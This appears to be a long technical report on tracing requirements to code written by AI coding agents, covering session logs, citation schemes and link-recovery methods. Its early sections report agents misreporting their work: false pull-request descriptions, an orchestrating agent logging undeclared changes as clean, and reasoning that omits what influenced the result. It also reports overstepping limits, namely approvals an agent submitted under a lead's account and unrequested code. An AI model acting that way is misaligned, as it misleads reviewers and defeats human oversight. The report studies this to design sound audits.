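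That helps explain the detector's low recall of 0.548. Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of its alarms were false. The kind of fault also varied by agent. Claims of changes that were never made accounted for 74.0% of GitHub Copilot's classified mismatches, while Cursor's agent more often left out something it had done (52.8%).

Some of the worst descriptions were probably unfinished drafts, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clearly mismatched descriptions (115 of 406), against 80.0% of the others. The lower rate is mildly reassuring, but those 115 descriptions will mislead anyone who later relies on them to explain the code.

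An agent that keeps the official log of its own work can misreport that work. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a set-up in which a main agent hands tasks to other agents, each with a list of files it may change. After every block of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory and must stop if it finds a change that no task declared. Over nine pieces of work, it recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped after only four of those 11. When Abdo and Brom read the log entries, they also found undeclared changes that the main agent had recorded as clean or absorbed into a new inventory.

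The agents doing the tasks behaved better than the one keeping the record. They left one undeclared change in the project folder, and most of the 11 recorded cases came from requests Abdo and Brom made during the work or from the surrounding software. Abdo and Brom ran all the work themselves and had no comparison group, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. They cite earlier research finding that agents overstate what they have completed, and they treat an agent's report as a claim rather than evidence. A company can act on that quite cheaply by having an ordinary program, instead of the agent, compare the files and write the log.

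An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions. The "internal reasoning" that GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says Copilot's logs show is text the model produced while working. This text can leave out what influenced the result, so it may not show an auditor why the agent did something. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

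Those models are now old and the questions were not programming tasks, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current coding agents. But the experiment is a good reason not to accept an agent's explanation just because it is sensible and was written at the time. *TraceCoder* deals with this by taking the failure message directly from the testing tool and storing the model's explanation separately. If a timeout in the log is immediately followed by the edit that added the retry, an auditor has evidence of what the agent was responding to without relying on its explanation.

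### Origin and approval

These records are good evidence of where code came from, at least when an agent wrote it through the tool, because a program logs each edit as it happens. A "human" label is weaker evidence, because Tracybot and Git AI attribute to the developer any code that no agent reported, including code she pasted from a chatbot in her browser. Such pasting may be common, since 22 of the 24 people in the Tracybot survey used chat assistants, more than used coding agents. A missing label is weaker evidence still. Cursor adds "Made with Cursor" to its agent's commits by default, but users can turn this off for themselves, and an administrator can turn it off for the whole company.

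The same records are evidence of authorisation only where a person approved a stated purpose. Suppose the agent's plan includes retrying a refund when the payment provider does not respond. If the developer replies "go ahead", the conversation is evidence that she approved the retry, though an auditor would still have to check whether she had the authority to approve it. If the agent instead added the retry later, while fixing a failed test, the log might contain the edit and even an explanation, but no approval, and her committing the code would not count as approval.

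Some features make this distinction easy to miss. Tracybot can turn a Tasklet into a decision record, a short document that sets out a problem, the options and the choice. It sensibly leaves the reasons and consequences for the developer to write. But it changes the record's status from "proposed" to "accepted" as soon as somebody commits the code, even if nobody has considered the decision. Similarly, GitHub's co-author label identifies the person who started the task, who may not have approved everything the agent did.

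Even an explicit approval may not come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. Of the 263 changes merged into the main version of the code after the company began enforcing this rule, 71 (27%) had no approval other than one an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. To support authorisation, a record must therefore distinguish what a person did from what an agent did under that person's name.

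### Storage, privacy and surveillance

The burden of storing conversations depends on how much a company keeps and where. *TraceCoder*'s databases were typically 52 to 68 kilobytes per task, and the largest was 480 kilobytes after a run of about two hours, but the tasks were small and a large company would accumulate many conversations. One participant in the Tracybot evaluation worried that every automated test run, which starts by downloading the project, would take longer if the record were stored with the code. Git AI avoids this by keeping the conversations outside Git. It also warns that when hundreds of developers write notes to the same place, their writes can interfere with one another, and suggests that large companies move to its hosted service.

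Storing a link instead of the full text also keeps sensitive material out of the code's history. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) presents this as a benefit of the shared format, since conversations can contain personal data. But the link is useful only as long as somebody keeps the conversation and lets the reader open it. A medical device manufacturer that has to explain its code for the life of the device would be wise to keep its own copy of the conversation.

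Anyone who keeps conversations has to assume that people will paste sensitive information into them. During testing, Albu and colleagues found that an early version of Tracybot could also capture sensitive files that the developer had told Git to ignore. According to Visual Studio Code's *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub*, the editor removes secrets such as passwords for online services before it uploads a session. But a company can't assume that this also removes a customer's name and bank details from a prompt about a failed refund.

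Developers' control over these records changed during 2026. In April, GitHub still said that session data from Copilot's command-line version stayed on the developer's machine. By June, Copilot was copying local sessions to the developer's GitHub account, according to GitHub's *Gain insights across your agent sessions with /chronicle* (2026). These copies are private by default, but mainly in the sense that colleagues can't see them. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) reports that large customers that manage their employees' accounts can send prompts, responses and tool calls from all versions of Copilot to a monitoring system as they occur.

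Deleting a session can protect a developer's privacy but make code harder to trace. A developer can delete a session she ran on her own machine, but a trace link that depends on GitHub's copy may then stop working. Users can archive sessions that ran on GitHub's servers but can't delete them, and everyone with access to the project can see them. This helps auditors, but it means a developer can't remove something careless she typed.

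Participants in the Tracybot study warned that managers could use such records to micromanage people or measure their performance. The concern is realistic, because Cognition promotes the same data as a basis for "management-level dashboards". Albu and colleagues leave rules about who may read stored conversations to future work, but a company should settle them before it starts recording. A developer who expects her manager to read every message may plan elsewhere and give the agent only the final instruction, which would leave very little of her reasoning in the record.

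## Making the agent cite a requirement in the code

A saved conversation shows what the developer asked for, but the reader still has to work out which requirement the code serves. A company can avoid this step by making the agent name the requirement while it writes the code. This produces a captured link with almost no extra work for the developer. But the link is only the agent's claim, so its value depends on what somebody checks afterwards.

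In spec-driven development, many of the links point from the specification to a file rather than from the code to a requirement, although such citations ought to be easy when the requirements exist before the code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal et al., 2026) extracted 435,401 references to code from task lists made with OpenSpec, one of the most widely used tools. In the payments system, such a task might name the refunds file as the place to implement R7, which would not tell a reader whether anyone asked for the automatic retry. According to its documentation, Amazon's spec-driven tool Kiro lets developers track individual requirements through implementation, and one of the 21 practitioners interviewed for the paper did get traceability from it.

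Some projects already cite requirements in their code. The developers of s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol, write comments that refer to requirements in design documents and internet standards, and generate a compliance report from those comments. Recent proposals extend this practice to coding agents.

### Three ways a citation can be wrong

Suppose the company tells its agent to cite a requirement for everything it writes in the payments system. The agent correctly cites R7 for the approval check. No requirement calls for the retry, so it has nothing correct to cite there.

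The agent might cite R70, although the system has only 50 requirements. A program can catch this invented identifier by comparing the citations with the list of requirements. Or the agent might leave the retry without a citation. A program can catch this too by listing code that cites nothing, provided the company has decided which code needs a citation.

The agent might also wrongly cite R7 on the retry. R7 exists, the citation has the right format, and the retry concerns refunds. To catch this kind of mistake, a person or a model has to read the requirement and the code together and judge whether the requirement calls for the code.

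### traceSDD: a comment on every line

In traceSDD, the agent adds a comment with a requirement identifier to every non-trivial line of code. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) describes identifiers with three levels, such as REQ-007.2.1. The company could split R7 into one point for the 500-euro limit and another for the rule that the two approvals must come from different employees. A reader could then see which line is supposed to enforce that rule. If no line cites it, she has good reason to suspect that the agent forgot it.

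The automatic check reports every requirement identifier that is cited in the code but missing from the specification. If the code cites R7, R12 and R70 and the specification runs from R1 to R50, the check reports R70. This takes only a text search, so it works in any programming language and does not depend on a model's judgement.

Panda tested the method on small Python programs, such as an email validator and a rate limiter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 20 tasks and GLM-5-turbo did 50. Each model worked under four conditions: traceSDD with citations, the same specification without citations, GitHub's Spec Kit, and OpenSpec. Panda ran each task in three fresh sessions per condition, which produced 840 programs (70 × 4 × 3).

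To measure detection, Panda planted errors in a copy of one program for each task. The errors were unrequested functions, imports of unauthorised libraries, and other unrequested additions, such as a cache for a function's results. All of them passed the tests, as the retry in the payments system does. The set difference detected 86.4% of the planted errors in Claude's programs and 88.0% in GLM's, while the other three conditions detected none. The set difference raised no false alarms in 210 checks of unaltered programs.

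### Why the detection rates prove little

The planted code cited identifiers such as REQ-099.1.1, which were in none of the specifications. A set difference was bound to find them, because it finds every cited identifier that is missing from the specifications. The experiment confirms that the text search works, but it doesn't test whether the method finds code that an agent adds unasked. Such code is a real problem. One developer told Agarwal and colleagues that the agent "starts doing all kinds of stuff that I didn't ask it to do". But an agent that adds an unrequested retry has no particular reason to label it with an identifier that isn't in the specification.

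The other conditions scored zero because their code contained no citations to search. These scores don't measure how well Spec Kit or OpenSpec would do with a check designed for them. The OpenSpec condition, for example, included separate files linking ranges of lines to the specification, so a program could have looked for planted lines that those files did not cover.

The absence of false alarms may be the more useful result. Neither model invented an identifier in 210 unaltered programs. If the programs were independent of one another, the true rate of invented identifiers could still be as high as about 1.4%, and it might be higher with hundreds of requirements instead of a short specification. The fault still seems rare, so a company that ran only this check would probably find very little.

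The detection figures are also inconsistent. Panda's results table gives 100% detection for each of the three kinds of error, yet the totals are 86.4% and 88.0% when they should also be 100%. Panda attributes the shortfall in Claude's programs to planted lines that cited nothing, which reduced detection to between 20% and 67% on four of the tasks. That would explain the totals, but then the 100% figures cannot be right. It also suggests that the check would do poorly on more natural errors that carry no false identifier, since it missed the planted code whenever the identifier was absent.

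In a better-controlled comparison, Panda compared the text of programs written for the same task in separate sessions, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. From the same specification, Claude's programs averaged 0.535 with citations and 0.745 without, and GLM's averaged 0.510 and 0.644. Panda attributes the greater variation with citations to the agent having to decide where to put each comment. But the comparison excluded comments, so their placement alone cannot explain the difference. Unless some comments were left in by mistake, the instruction to cite must have changed the code itself. Every program passed its tests, so the instruction did no measurable harm, but a modest loss of quality would not show up on tasks that every program passes.

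The paper is a single-author preprint, and there are other reasons for caution. Panda hypothesized in advance that traceSDD would beat Spec Kit on consistency by an effect size of more than 0.5, then reported the hypothesis as supported although the effects were only 0.47 and 0.42. Some references also don't match the claims they support. The paper cites a study of casual contributors to software projects as a survey of traceability tools, and it cites a paper about how language models improve with size as the source for a similarity measure from research on copied code. Its references are all worth checking before reuse.

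### Looking for code that cites nothing

Panda recommends a second check for lines without a citation. At least one existing tool, the open-source tracey, has something similar. It reads requirement identifiers from comments, and the agent instructions from its developer, bearcove, include a command that lists code with no requirement reference. In the payments system, that command would list the retry if the agent had left it uncited.

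Requiring a citation is difficult because a lot of ordinary code serves no particular requirement. The refunds file needs lines that load libraries, open a database connection and write to a log. traceSDD exempts trivial lines, but somebody has to define "trivial", and a broad definition could also exempt the retry if switching it on takes only one line.

Rejecting any change that contains uncited code creates a worse problem, because the agent can get the retry accepted by citing R7 for it. A program can find a missing identifier but can't tell when one is misapplied. It would be safer to let the agent mark code as having no requirement and send that code to a person, who can remove it or approve a new requirement. DO-178C's procedure for derived requirements works in much the same way.

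The agent must not be able to approve the new requirement itself. Otherwise, it could add R51, "retry a refund when the provider does not answer", and then correctly cite R51 in the retry code. This is a realistic risk in spec-driven projects. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied had agents draft their specifications, and most of those who did not build such tools themselves read the drafts only partially or had other agents review them.

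### ReqToCode: requirements that the compiler checks

A comment is plain text, so a misspelled identifier can stay in the code indefinitely unless somebody runs a separate check. In *ReqToCode*, Thorsten Schlathölter proposes using the compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, for this check. A generator reads the requirements from the company's tracking system, such as Jira, and writes a code file with one named element for each. In Java, R7 might become a constant called R7_SECOND_APPROVAL_ABOVE_500_EUROS.

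The developer or agent then puts this constant in an annotation, a label that the compiler reads, above the method that checks for the second approval. A different annotation links the tests of that method to R7. If the agent cites R70, the program won't compile because no constant has that name. The compiler removes the Java annotations, so they don't slow the program down.

When the company withdraws a requirement such as R7, the generator first marks its constant as deprecated, and the compiler warns developers wherever the code still refers to it. After a grace period, the generator deletes the constant, and any remaining reference breaks the build. Schlathölter intends this to make the team remove the reference, link the code to another requirement or challenge the withdrawal. But a coding agent told to repair the build might replace R7 with any other constant that exists, and the program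 would compile again. A company that uses this design with agents should therefore have a person review every change to a citation.

Because the references are ordinary code, a program can count them for any version in the project's history. One report lists the requirements that have no reference in the product's code and those that have none in its tests. A second report compares dates and flags any requirement that someone edited after the last change to the code that cites it, which is a sensible prompt for a review. It also flags code that changed when the requirement did not, but almost every bug fix would trigger this warning, so developers would probably learn to ignore it.

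In Schlathölter's main example, the code still compiles after a requirement's title changes because the identifier stays the same. But in the Java version, the title is part of the constant's name, so a new title would rename the constant and break every reference to it. Before building this design, a team needs to decide whether to leave the title out of the name or accept that rewording a title will break the build.

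*ReqToCode* acknowledges two limits. A developer can cite a requirement on code that does not implement it, and the system cannot detect when someone implements a requirement without citing it. The build fails only if code refers to a constant that doesn't exist, so a retry with no annotation compiles normally. *ReqToCode* overlooks this second limit when it later claims that code without a valid reference "fails to build regardless of its origin".

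Schlathölter reports no experiment, but he has a working version called Ariadne, for Java, C and C++, and uses it to trace Ariadne's own requirements. This shows that the design is practical for at least one project. There is little need to test whether the compiler rejects R70, since compilers reject undefined names. An experiment would help show whether agents choose the right constant, which one developer's use of his own tool cannot establish.

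### TraceDev: a validator that keeps a graph

traceSDD and ReqToCode both depend on whoever writes the code to cite the requirement. In TraceDev, a separate agent makes the links. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDev*, divide the work among five agents. The first rewrites the requirement in a standard form, the second designs the software, the third writes the code and the fourth tests it. The fifth, called the validator, keeps a graph that connects the requirement to the design and the design to the code.

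TraceDev starts from a use case, a step-by-step description of how someone uses the system. For R7, one step might be that a second employee approves the refund. The validator uses a language model to identify which parts of the design correspond to this step, and the model might return a planned method called approveRefund. An ordinary program then searches the structure of the generated code for a definition or call that matches the method. If it finds one in the refunds file, it adds a link from the design to that file.

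When a step has no matching design, or a design element has no matching code, the validator reports the gap to the agent responsible, which has up to three rounds to fix it. This makes the record useful during development, because the agent can add a forgotten approval check before any person sees the code.

The search is less suited to finding code that nobody requested, because it starts from the use case and works towards the code. The graph also records only whole files on the code side, so the retry does not appear as a gap if it shares a file with the approval check. The second half of the search also does not establish what the linked code does. A method called approveRefund will match the design by name even if it approves every refund automatically.

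Chen and colleagues evaluated the code that TraceDev produced, not the links in its graph. They used 125 use cases from eTour and SMOS, a school administration system. A language model wrote tests from the use cases and the original human-written code, and the researchers kept the 2,141 tests that the original code passed. To measure semantic coverage, they had a model judge whether the generated code contained the behaviour that each test checked. The success rate was the share of tests that the generated code passed.

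On eTour with Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev reached 71.7% semantic coverage and a 53.6% success rate. ChatDev, an earlier multi-agent system, reached 47.3% and 23.4%. Results on SMOS and with DeepSeek-V3.2 also favoured TraceDev. Three experienced developers rated the programs for 20 use cases on a four-point scale. TraceDev averaged 3.60 to 3.66, while its competitors averaged less than 3.

To measure each agent's contribution, Chen and colleagues removed the agents one at a time on eTour with DeepSeek-V3.2. Without the validator, semantic coverage fell from 54.8% to 39.9%, the largest drop for any agent. The validator therefore seems to help the other agents keep track of what they were supposed to build. But removing it took away both the graph and the extra rounds of feedback, so an agent that only reread the use case and reported omissions might have helped just as much.

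None of these numbers measures the precision or recall of the links. eTour is also a benchmark for link recovery, but its ground truth covers the original code. TraceDev writes new files, so somebody would have to judge the new links by hand. Chen and colleagues describe the graph as an approximate structure that only has to be good enough to guide repairs, and they acknowledge that wrong links can cause unnecessary changes. This is reasonable for a development aid, but an auditor would need much stronger evidence before relying on the graph as a trace record.

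The three designs deal with the citation faults as follows.

| Fault | traceSDD | ReqToCode | TraceDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: the retry cites R70 | The set difference finds it | The compiler finds it | Unlikely to arise, since a program takes the requirements from the use case |
| Missing: the retry cites nothing | Only an extra check for uncited lines finds it | Nothing finds it | Nothing finds it if the retry is in a linked file |
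| Misapplied: the retry cites R7 | Nothing finds it | Nothing finds it | Nothing finds it |

Schlathölter suggests that a language model could look for misapplied identifiers by judging whether code plausibly implements the requirement it cites. This is easier than finding links without any citations, because the model only has to compare one requirement with one piece of code. *ReqToCode* only proposes this check, and the model's judgement can be wrong, unlike the compiler's check. Testing whether code meets its requirement helps in some cases, but a retry can pass every test of R7 even if R7 doesn't require one.

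### How often agents cite the right requirement

The usefulness of these citations depends on how often an agent that cites a real requirement cites the right one. No published study seems to have measured this. Existing experiments measure related abilities, and their results should not be used as estimates of this rate.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) tested whether coding agents could both explain a client's requirements and implement them. Depending on the model, 86.3% to 91.3% of the requirements that an agent explained correctly passed their tests, and the other 9% to 14% failed. An agent can therefore understand R7 and still write a faulty approval check with an authoritative-looking citation. The agents did not cite requirements in their code, however, so the result shows how often the code met the requirements rather than how accurate citations would be.

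In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model wrote requirements by reading existing code and named the functions that supposedly implemented each one. A second agent checked whether the code implemented the requirement, and a third collected the relevant code to help a person judge. An agent citing R7 has a harder job than the first model because it must choose among requirements that people have already written, and sometimes none of them applies.

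*On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (2025) offers a way to measure citations, although it had models locate requirements in code that already existed. For each requirement, it compares the lines that the model selected with the lines that really implement the requirement. Suppose the approval check has 15 lines. The agent cites R7 on 12 of them and on all 8 lines of the retry. Then:

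Citation precision = 12 / (12 + 8) = 0.60

Citation recall = 12 / 15 = 0.80

The set difference would report no errors here, because R7 is a real requirement. The compiler would not object either.

A company could estimate its own agent's precision by taking a random sample of citations and having an engineer judge each one from the requirement and the code, without reading the agent's explanation first. If 90 of 100 were right, the true share of correct citations would probably be between about 83% and 94%. The engineer should judge "related to R7" and "required by R7" separately, because the retry could be related to R7 without being required by it.

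## Recovering missing links by word matching and trained models

Older code usually doesn't cite requirements, and neither does code written by an agent that wasn't told to. To get trace links for such code, a company has to compare its requirements with the finished files. Researchers have automated this comparison since the early 2000s, first by matching words and later by training models on links that people had already made. Large language models have largely replaced both approaches, but the older methods are still worth understanding because they cost very little to run and their mistakes show what makes the task hard.

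### Scoring files against a requirement

Word matching treats the requirement as a search query and each code file as a document. A program scores each file's similarity to the requirement, ranks the files and proposes those above a cut-off as candidate links. The cut-off can be a minimum score or a number of files. If the company takes the top eight files for each of the payments system's 50 requirements, it gets 400 candidate links. But one requirement may concern a single file and another twenty, so any fixed number will be too high for some requirements and too low for others.

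Before scoring, the program splits names such as approveRefund into separate words, drops numbers and common words such as "a", "above" and "needs", and reduces related words to one stem, so that "approve" and "approval" count as the same word. This leaves five words from R7: refund, euro, second, employee and approval.

These words are not equally useful. A file that contains "euro" could concern almost anything in a payments system, whereas "approval" narrows the search a good deal. The usual weighting is called tf-idf, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In the form that Guo and colleagues give in their 2024 chapter, it is:

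weight = tf × log₂(n / df)

Here tf is how often the word occurs in the document, n is the number of documents, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. Suppose the 200 files of the payments system use the relevant words as follows.

| Words | Files that contain each word | log₂(200 / df) |
|---|---|---|
| refund, approval, payout, report, retry | 25 | 3 |
| employee, second, limit | 50 | 2 |
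| euro | 100 | 1 |

R7 contains each of its five words once, so its weights are 3 for refund, 3 for approval, 2 for employee, 2 for second and 1 for euro. The program calculates weights for each file in the same way and compares them with R7's by cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ(r × f) / (√Σr² × √Σf²)

In this formula, r is a word's weight in the requirement and f is its weight in the file. The result is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The division keeps long files from scoring highly just because they contain more words.

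This example uses three short files. The refunds file, which here contains only the approval check, has weights of 3 for "refund", 6 for "approval" and 4 for "employee". Its similarity to R7 is (3×3 + 3×6 + 2×4) / (√27 × √61) = 35 / 40.6 = 0.86.

| File | Words left after simplifying | Similarity to R7 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds file | refund, approval (twice), employee (twice) | 0.86 |
| Monthly refund report | refund (twice), report (twice), euro | 0.43 |
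| Payout file | payout (twice), limit, euro | 0.03 |

The payout file holds any customer payment above 500 euros until somebody approves it, which is part of what R7 requires. But the file uses the word "payout" where R7 uses "refund", so the two share only the word "euro", and the file ranks far below a report that has nothing to do with approvals. With "refund" in place of "payout", the file would have scored nearly 0.6 and come second.

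Lowering the cut-off to 0.03 would catch the payout file but also let in many of the other files that mention euros. *Traceability Transformed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in industrial-sized datasets, where the methods of the time often had extremely low precision when they found more than 90% of the links.

Shared words can also mislead. Suppose the code for the automatic retry contains "refund" twice, "retry" once and "second" once, because it makes a second attempt. Scored by itself, this code reaches 0.60. In R7, "second" refers to a second employee, but the program compares only the words, not their meanings. A company that relied on this score would link R7 to the retry code, which nobody requested.

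Some correct links join texts that share no useful words. *Generating and Visualizing Trace Link Explanations* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a requirement that a robot move to the next position in its task plan. The matching design statement has a control unit publish an "AckermannDriveStamped message". A robotics engineer would know that such messages carry speeds and steering angles, but a program that counts words cannot connect the two.

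### Latent semantic indexing

One remedy is to infer from the files themselves which words are used similarly. Latent semantic indexing (LSI) starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each document. It uses singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra, to break this table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. LSI then keeps only the strongest patterns.

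Suppose one file contains only the words "refund" and "customer" and another contains only "payout" and "customer". Keeping just the strongest pattern changes the table like this.

| Word | Refund file before | Payout file before | Refund file after | Payout file after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| payout | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| customer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both files mention customers, so LSI now treats the payout file as partly about refunds. Its similarity to the query "refund" rises from 0 to 0.41. But the similarity of the file that contains "refund" falls from 0.71 to 0.41, so the program can no longer rank one above the other. Keeping more patterns preserves more distinctions but merges fewer synonyms. Most of the studies cited in Guo and colleagues' chapter kept either 10 to 20 dimensions or between 20% and 50% of the original number.

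LSI can relate payouts to refunds only if enough files use the two words alongside similar words. In later comparisons, it often failed to improve on plain word matching. Researchers usually measure ranking quality with mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when correct files rank nearer the top. In the example, R7's two correct files ranked first and third. Precision was 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, which gives an average of 0.83. MAP is the mean of this average over all requirements.

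On a large set of train-control documents, latent semantic indexing (LSI) had a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.451, against 0.423 for word matching, but the difference was not statistically significant. On three open-source projects that Lin and colleagues used, LSI's MAP was far lower, at 0.109 to 0.147 against 0.506 to 0.703.

### The first experiments

Antoniol, De Lucia and colleagues popularized treating link recovery as a search problem with *Recovering Traceability Links between Code and Documentation* (2002). They traced the C++ code of LEDA, a library of algorithms, to its manual pages, and the Java code of Albergate, a hotel management system, to its functional requirements. For each system, they compared a vector method like the one above with a probabilistic one, and varied how many of the top-ranked documents they accepted. In the workshop report, Antoniol and colleagues credit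 the paper with attracting many researchers who hoped to automate tracing fully.

The 2002 paper assumed that programmers choose meaningful names, so that terms from the application's domain, such as hotels or payments, reappear in the code. Coding agents probably fit this assumption well, since an agent with R7 in its instructions is likely to use words like "refund" and "approval" in its names. Those names would help a tool find the approval check, but they would also make the retry look more relevant to R7, because the agent would use the same words there.

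In 2003, Andrian Marcus and Jonathan Maletic applied LSI to the same two systems. They reported good results compared with the earlier methods and needed less preparation of the text. Using the same systems made the comparison useful, but two small systems were too few to show which method was better in general.

In 2006, Jane Huffman Hayes and colleagues used NASA documents to link high-level requirements to low-level ones rather than to code. They tried tf-idf, LSI and a thesaurus, in which a person lists words that mean nearly the same thing. An entry pairing "payout" with "refund" would fix the payments example, but someone would have to know to pair them. Hayes and colleagues also proposed a scale for judging results, on which 60% recall and 20% precision were enough to be acceptable, even though 20% precision means that four out of five candidate links are wrong.

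Data remained scarce for years. When researchers met in 2005 to plan joint work on traceability, they had two shared datasets, both from Hayes, which the workshop report describes as too small to support general conclusions. By 2017 there were more than 16. In a retrospective with the same title as the 2002 paper, Antoniol, Canfora and De Lucia (2025) say that the earlier paper opened the way for search methods throughout software engineering, but that AI now poses "unprecedented challenges".

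### What calls and inheritance add

Plain word matching scores each file separately, even though files depend on one another. If the refunds file calls a function in the payout file, the payout file may well help to implement R7 too. A tool can therefore raise the score of any file that a well-matched file calls, imports or inherits from. If it adds half of the refunds file's score to the payout file's score, the payout file rises from 0.03 to 0.46 and moves just ahead of the monthly report.

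*Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the tourism system eTour. One use case lets an operator add a cultural heritage object. A manager class is easy to match to it because it contains a method called insertCulturalHeritage. Another class, which checks that the object's data are complete, shares few words with the use case, but the manager class imports it, and the import reveals the missing link.

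Still, a call is weak evidence of purpose. The refunds file probably calls logging code, as almost every other file does. The retry also calls the same payment function as an approved refund, so a tool that follows calls will tend to link the retry to R7. Code structure is a good way to find the files an implementation needs, but a much less reliable way to separate what R7 requires from what an agent added alongside it.

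Researchers have often combined code structure with other evidence. Zou and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of requirement-to-code recovery from 2020 to mid-2025, and 14 supplemented text similarity in some way. Their own trained model represents requirements and files as points in a graph, with files connected by imports, inheritance and calls. The model updates its description of each file from the files connected to it. It also compares smaller parts of the code, such as method names, and learns from a few links that people have confirmed.

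Across 12 projects, this model's average F1 (which weights precision and recall equally) was 3.68% higher than that of HGNNLink, the best earlier method. HGNNLink already used dependencies between files, so the improvement does not measure how much structure contributes by itself.

### A network trained on train-control documents

A trained model learns from pairs that people have marked as linked or unlinked, rather than following fixed rules about words. *Semantically Enhanced Software Traceability Using Deep Learning Techniques* (Guo, Cheng and Cleland-Huang, 2017) describes one built for a system that prevents train accidents. The model linked requirements to written design descriptions, not to code.

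The researchers first gave every word a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. They learned these embeddings from 52.7 megabytes of text about train control. Adding Wikipedia usually didn't help, perhaps because words such as "administrator" have a more specific meaning in train control. A recurrent neural network then processed each document word by word and condensed it into a single list of numbers. The last part of the network compared the lists for two documents and estimated the probability of a link between them.

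The dataset had 1,651 requirements and 466 design descriptions. Of the 769,366 possible pairs, only 1,387 (0.18%) were true links. To keep the network from predicting "no link" for every pair, the researchers trained it in each round on all the true links in the training data and an equal number of wrong pairs, newly chosen at random for that round.

When trained on 45% of the pairs and tested on another 45%, the network had a MAP of 0.598, compared with 0.423 for word matching. With 80% of the pairs for training and only 10% for testing, it reached 0.834, but most of that increase came from the smaller test. On the same small test, the network with the original training data scored 0.803, and word matching rose to 0.625. A smaller test is easier because fewer wrong documents can rank above the correct one. MAP figures from tests of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and a company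 with thousands of files should expect lower scores than a small benchmark suggests.

One of the network's mistakes was to give a probability of 97.27% to a link between a requirement to let administrators view the system's internal errors and a design for a panel that displays messages and events. Both concern administrators looking at events, but the panel shows only events from external railway systems. The texts are related, but the design does not implement the requirement. The link between the retry and R7 is wrong for the same reason.

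### T-BERT and its training in three stages

Lin and colleagues reduced the need for labelled links by training their model, T-BERT, on other data first. T-BERT builds on BERT, a language model introduced by Google in 2018 that learns by filling in words removed from a text. The researchers started with CodeBERT, Microsoft's version for code. They then trained it to judge whether a description belonged to a function, using 824,342 Python functions, each paired with its programmer's short description. They used trace links only in the third stage.

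These links connected issues to commits in the open-source projects Pgcli, Flask and Keras. An issue is a bug report or request in a project's tracker, and each commit has a short message about the change. Each project had 530 to 753 links after cleaning, and the researchers used 80% of them for training. The table gives the MAP on the remaining test data, counting only the first three places in each ranking.

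| Method | Pgcli | Flask | Keras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.506 | 0.540 | 0.703 |
| Recurrent network, better of two versions | 0.128 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| T-BERT, most accurate design | 0.859 | 0.920 | 0.990 |

The recurrent network did worse than simple word matching because it memorised its few training links and couldn't generalise from them. T-BERT had learned useful patterns in English and code before it was trained on links. The training stage with Python functions improved results in most cases, although for this design it lowered the MAP on Flask from 0.952 to 0.920.

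The most accurate design was slow because it read every possible pair of issue and commit together. For 52 issues and 52 commits, this took about 90 minutes on the researchers' graphics card. Another design read each text once and then compared the results, which took under three minutes and was only slightly less accurate on most measures. The payments system would need 10,000 readings with the first design and 250 with the second.

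The test was easier than real use in two ways. Lin and colleagues removed every issue and commit that had no recorded link, which reduced Pgcli from 1,197 issues and 2,191 commits to 522 and 531. T-BERT was therefore never tested on a commit that belonged to no issue, although a company looking for orphan code needs a tool that can leave code unlinked. They also reported the best F-score over all possible cut-offs, and a company could not find that cut-off without already knowing the correct links.

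### Why commits are easier to link than requirements

T-BERT's scores do not show how well it would link requirements to code, but Liu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on T-BERT, describe the scores as results for "tracing from requirements to code". In 2025, Zou and colleagues put the best method for linking issues to commits at an F1 of about 0.95, and the best for linking requirements to code at about 0.70.

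They looked for an explanation in the words themselves. For each of 99 projects, they calculated what share of the words in a pair of texts appeared in both, and compared the average for true links with the average for wrong pairs:

difference ratio = (share in true links − share in wrong pairs) / share in wrong pairs

True pairs of issues and commits shared 465% more words than wrong pairs, but true pairs of requirements and code shared only 94% more. In SMOS, the school administration system, true pairs shared no more words than wrong ones, so matching words there is close to guessing.

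Zou and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the difference between prose and programming languages. This explains part of the gap, since a commit includes a message in ordinary English. But it doesn't fit their own results for links between two sets of requirements, both written in prose. The difference ratio there was only 126%, and a standard language model's average F1 was 0.353, lower than the 0.382 it achieved for links between requirements and code.

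An issue and its commit also describe the same event, which probably matters more. A developer reads a report that large refunds fail, fixes the fault and writes a commit message about large refunds failing. The commit contains little besides that fix. R7 may be months older than the code, and the code's author may never have read it. The refunds file also does many things besides checking approvals. R7 can apply to several files, whereas almost every issue in the cleaned T-BERT data had exactly one commit.

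Commits also provide their own training data. Developers often type the issue's number into the commit message, so researchers can collect thousands of links automatically. These links are imperfect because people forget the number or put several changes into one commit. Developers don't routinely type a requirement's number, such as "R7", into a code file unless their company has adopted a citation system. Of the 99 projects that Zou and colleagues collected, 71 had links between issues and commits and only 17 had links between requirements and code.

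### Inventing training data

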